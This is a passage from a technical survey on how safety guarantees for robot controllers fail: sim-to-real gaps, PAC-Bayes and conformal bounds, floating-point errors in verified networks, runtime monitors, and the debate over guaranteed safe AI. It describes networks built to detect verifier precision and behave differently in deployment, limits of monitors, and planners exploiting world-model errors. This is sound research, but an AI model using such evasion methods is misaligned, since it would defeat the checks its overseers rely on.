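The guarantee is weaker than this record suggests. A step on the Robotarium lasts 0.033 seconds, so a limit that fails on one step in 200 may fail about once every 6.6 seconds. The robot also visits different states when it follows a controller than when it is given random commands. The simulations draw each disturbance at random, so pushes in opposite directions tend to cancel, whereas a real robot with a bent axle drifts the same way at every step. A proof that covered every disturbance within the limit would account for this drift, but Akella and colleagues did not attempt one.

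A single gap for all states is also crude. The 0.198 figure combines position and heading error, and a Robotarium robot can drive at most 0.0066 metres in one step, so most of the gap is probably heading error. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) instead computes a gap that depends on the state and the action, so the disturbance is large only where the model is poor. This gap holds over the whole state space with a stated probability, but it bounds only the average next state, and noise in a single step can exceed it. An earlier study, *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022), found that the measured gap differed enough between environments to distinguish them, so a gap measured in one environment is not safe to use in another.

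### Guarantees for unfamiliar rooms

A robot that steers by camera also has to work in rooms that nobody has measured. *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (2022) trains a controller in simulation together with a backup controller, which takes over whenever a learned safety estimate predicts a collision. A second round of training uses the Lab, a set of 1,000 simulated rooms that are more realistic.

The guarantee comes from PAC-Bayes theory, which applies to a random choice among many controllers. Let $P_0$ be the distribution of controllers before the second round and $P$ the distribution after it. In its simplest form, the bound takes the average success rate in the $N$ training rooms and subtracts

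$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0) + \ln(2\sqrt{N}/\delta)}{2N}}$$

where KL measures how far training has moved the distribution and δ is the chance that the bound is wrong. With $N = 1{,}000$ and δ = 0.01, the subtraction is at least 0.066. With 100 rooms it would be at least 0.195.

For the realistic rooms, the bound was 0.708 for avoiding collisions and 0.701 for also reaching the goal. In new simulated rooms, the rates were 0.794 and 0.786. A walking robot then made three runs in each of ten real rooms, with rates of 0.867 and 0.767.

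The real runs agree with the bound, but the bound does not cover them because it applies to rooms drawn at random from the same source as the Lab, which was itself a simulation. The researchers picked the ten real rooms because they resembled the Lab. Three runs in one room also do not count as three independent tests. In one room, the backup controller kept steering the robot away from the centre, and the robot never finished.

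*Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024) applies conformal prediction to a robot's obstacle detector. A neural network draws boxes around the chairs in view, and the method enlarges the boxes. For each calibration room, it finds how much the boxes must grow to contain every visible chair from every sampled position. Each room therefore counts as one measurement, scored by its worst error. Enlarging the boxes by 0.73 metres was enough for a new room with 85 per cent probability. The robot begins with large blocked areas and clears them as it sees the chairs from other positions.

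In tests across 30 real layouts, 90 per cent of the robot's runs were safe. Another calibration, at the same nominal 85 per cent level, averaged the errors over rooms and positions and gave an enlargement of only 0.02 metres. With this calibration, the robot mistook part of a chair for free space in every run and hit a chair in half of them.

This failure could happen even with correct mathematics. The second calibration bounded the error at an average position, but a run passes through many positions, and one bad view is enough to cause a collision. The controller also chooses where to go based on what it detects, so if it mistakes a gap between two chairs for free space, it drives towards the place where the detector is wrong. Dixit and colleagues call this closed-loop distribution shift. They avoid it by calibrating for the worst position, which does not depend on what the controller does.

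The guarantee does not strictly extend to the hardware, because the calibration rooms were simulated and the real test rooms had four to eight chairs, while the simulated test rooms had one to five.

The number of real runs also limits what they can confirm. The last column below gives the lowest success rate that is still compatible with the runs at 95 per cent confidence, treating them as independent:

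| Study | Guarantee | Result on hardware | Rate the runs support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akella and colleagues, Robotarium | 99%, on the widened model | 40 of 40 | 93% |
| Akella and colleagues, walking robot | 99%, on the widened model | 10 of 10 | 74% |
| *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real*, safety | 70.8% | 26 of 30 | 72% |
| Dixit and colleagues | 85% | 27 of 30 | 76% |

Only the lowest of these guarantees has enough runs behind it, and those runs shared ten rooms.

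### The controller's own arithmetic

The controller can differ from its model too. Many verifiers treat a neural network as a function of real numbers, but the deployed network uses floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, because the numbers the format can represent near that value are 8 apart.

If a network computes $(x + 10^8) - 10^8$ and brakes when the result is at least 1, a verifier that uses real-number arithmetic can prove that it brakes at $x = 2$, because the result equals $x$. On a device that uses 32-bit floating point, $2 + 10^8$ rounds to $10^8$, so the result is 0 and the network doesn't brake. If the software instead subtracts first and then adds $x$, the result is 2 and the network brakes. The order of operations can vary between processors and software libraries, so the same weights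 can pass a test on one machine and fail it on another.

Jia and Rinard showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021) that this affects ordinary image classifiers. They looked for images that a verifier only just accepted as robust, then altered them slightly so that the deployed network classified them differently, which the verifier had ruled out.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, show that even a verifier that handles its own rounding errors carefully may bound only the exact real-number output, and the deployed output can lie outside that bound. They built networks that detect the precision or the order of the operations and change their behaviour in response. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. These networks are deliberately malicious, and a normally trained controller is unlikely to contain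 such a mechanism, but a buyer who receives a network along with a proof cannot assume that it was trained normally.

For a controller that outputs the action directly, rounding error can be treated as another small disturbance. If the network's output can be wrong by $e$ and the next state changes by at most $L$ per unit of action, the proof needs an extra $Le$ in δ. This allowance is not enough when the network picks the action with the highest score, because a tiny error can change the action completely. The proof then has to cover both actions wherever their scores are closer than the possible error. Jia and Rinard avoided this problem for the aircraft networks by rounding the inputs and running every case on the deployed software, but that approach works only if the hardware and software then stay the same.

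### Checking the model while the system runs

Tests before deployment cannot rule out later changes, so the system can also check its assumptions as it runs. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives such checks from a verified hybrid model and proves them correct. A model monitor compares the last two measurements and raises an alarm if the model does not allow the step between them. A controller monitor checks each new decision before it takes effect. A prediction monitor checks whether the system would remain safe after that decision if the motion deviated from the model by up to a given amount.

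For the halving map with an allowed error of δ, the model monitor is a single inequality:

$$|x_k - 0.5\,x_{k-1}| \le \delta$$

With δ = 0.5, the most the proof tolerates, the worn machine triggers the alarm on step 161. The state is then 0.993 and the next step leaves the safe region, so any fallback that takes a full step to act is too late. With δ = 0.05, the alarm triggers on the first step, when the state is 0.202 instead of 0.1, so it is better to set the alarm just above the error of a healthy machine than at the limit of the proof. A sensor error of up to 0.02 would account for at most 0.03 of the difference and cause no false alarms.

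An alarm helps only if the system can then do something safe. A wheeled robot can stop, but an aircraft in flight cannot, so the fallback needs its own proof, which must hold in conditions where the main model has just failed. The prediction monitor is used because it acts while the model is still valid.

Probabilities are much harder to monitor. If the chance of a failure rises from 0.0001 to 0.001 per step, no single step contradicts the model, and the system will run for 1,000 steps on average before the first failure. The monitor may therefore raise no alarm until an accident happens. Monitors can also check only what the sensors measure. When the sensors do detect a new obstacle, engineers may be able to repair the certificate instead of shutting the system down permanently, as described in the section on neural certificates.

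### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes this kind of argument for advanced AI systems in general. In its framework, a world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the AI meets the specification in the world model. The world model may be probabilistic, and it must represent its own uncertainty. The paper ranks possible world models by how much assurance each gives. Models proved to be sound abstractions of the laws of physics rank near the top, and such a proof would apply the covering rule from the first section to those laws.

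Dickson (2024) objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that such a world model is out of reach for the dangers that matter most. A proof about symbols applies to the physical world only as far as the symbols describe it. For example, to prove that a new DNA sequence is harmless, a model would have to predict what the sequence does in a human body. Nobody has equations that predict this with a known error, and nobody could measure the body's starting state in enough detail to use them.

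Ammann (2025), who co-wrote the original proposal, accepts in *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a guarantee is always relative to a world model, but defends the approach for bounded tasks, where an adequate model is more realistic than a model of everything. A model can also be cautious instead of accurate. For example, a DNA synthesizer that makes only sequences from an approved list doesn't need a model of the human body, although it will reject many harmless requests.

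The reply is convincing for tasks of that kind, but it leaves much of what Dickson disputed undefended. The robot examples in this section are very simple, involving a unicycle model, a room with chairs and a few seconds of motion. Even there, the confidence levels for the measured errors covered only one step or one room, and they depended on repeated samples from unchanging conditions. An AI system that acts on markets or on public opinion offers no independent repetitions to sample, and people change their behaviour in response to it.

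A capable planner makes the problem worse. It searches for the actions that score best in the world model, and some of those score well only because the model is wrong about them. Dixit's robot accidentally chose such actions when it drove into spaces it had misjudged. A world model that is accurate on average does not protect against such a search, so its stated error bound has to hold for every action the planner could choose.
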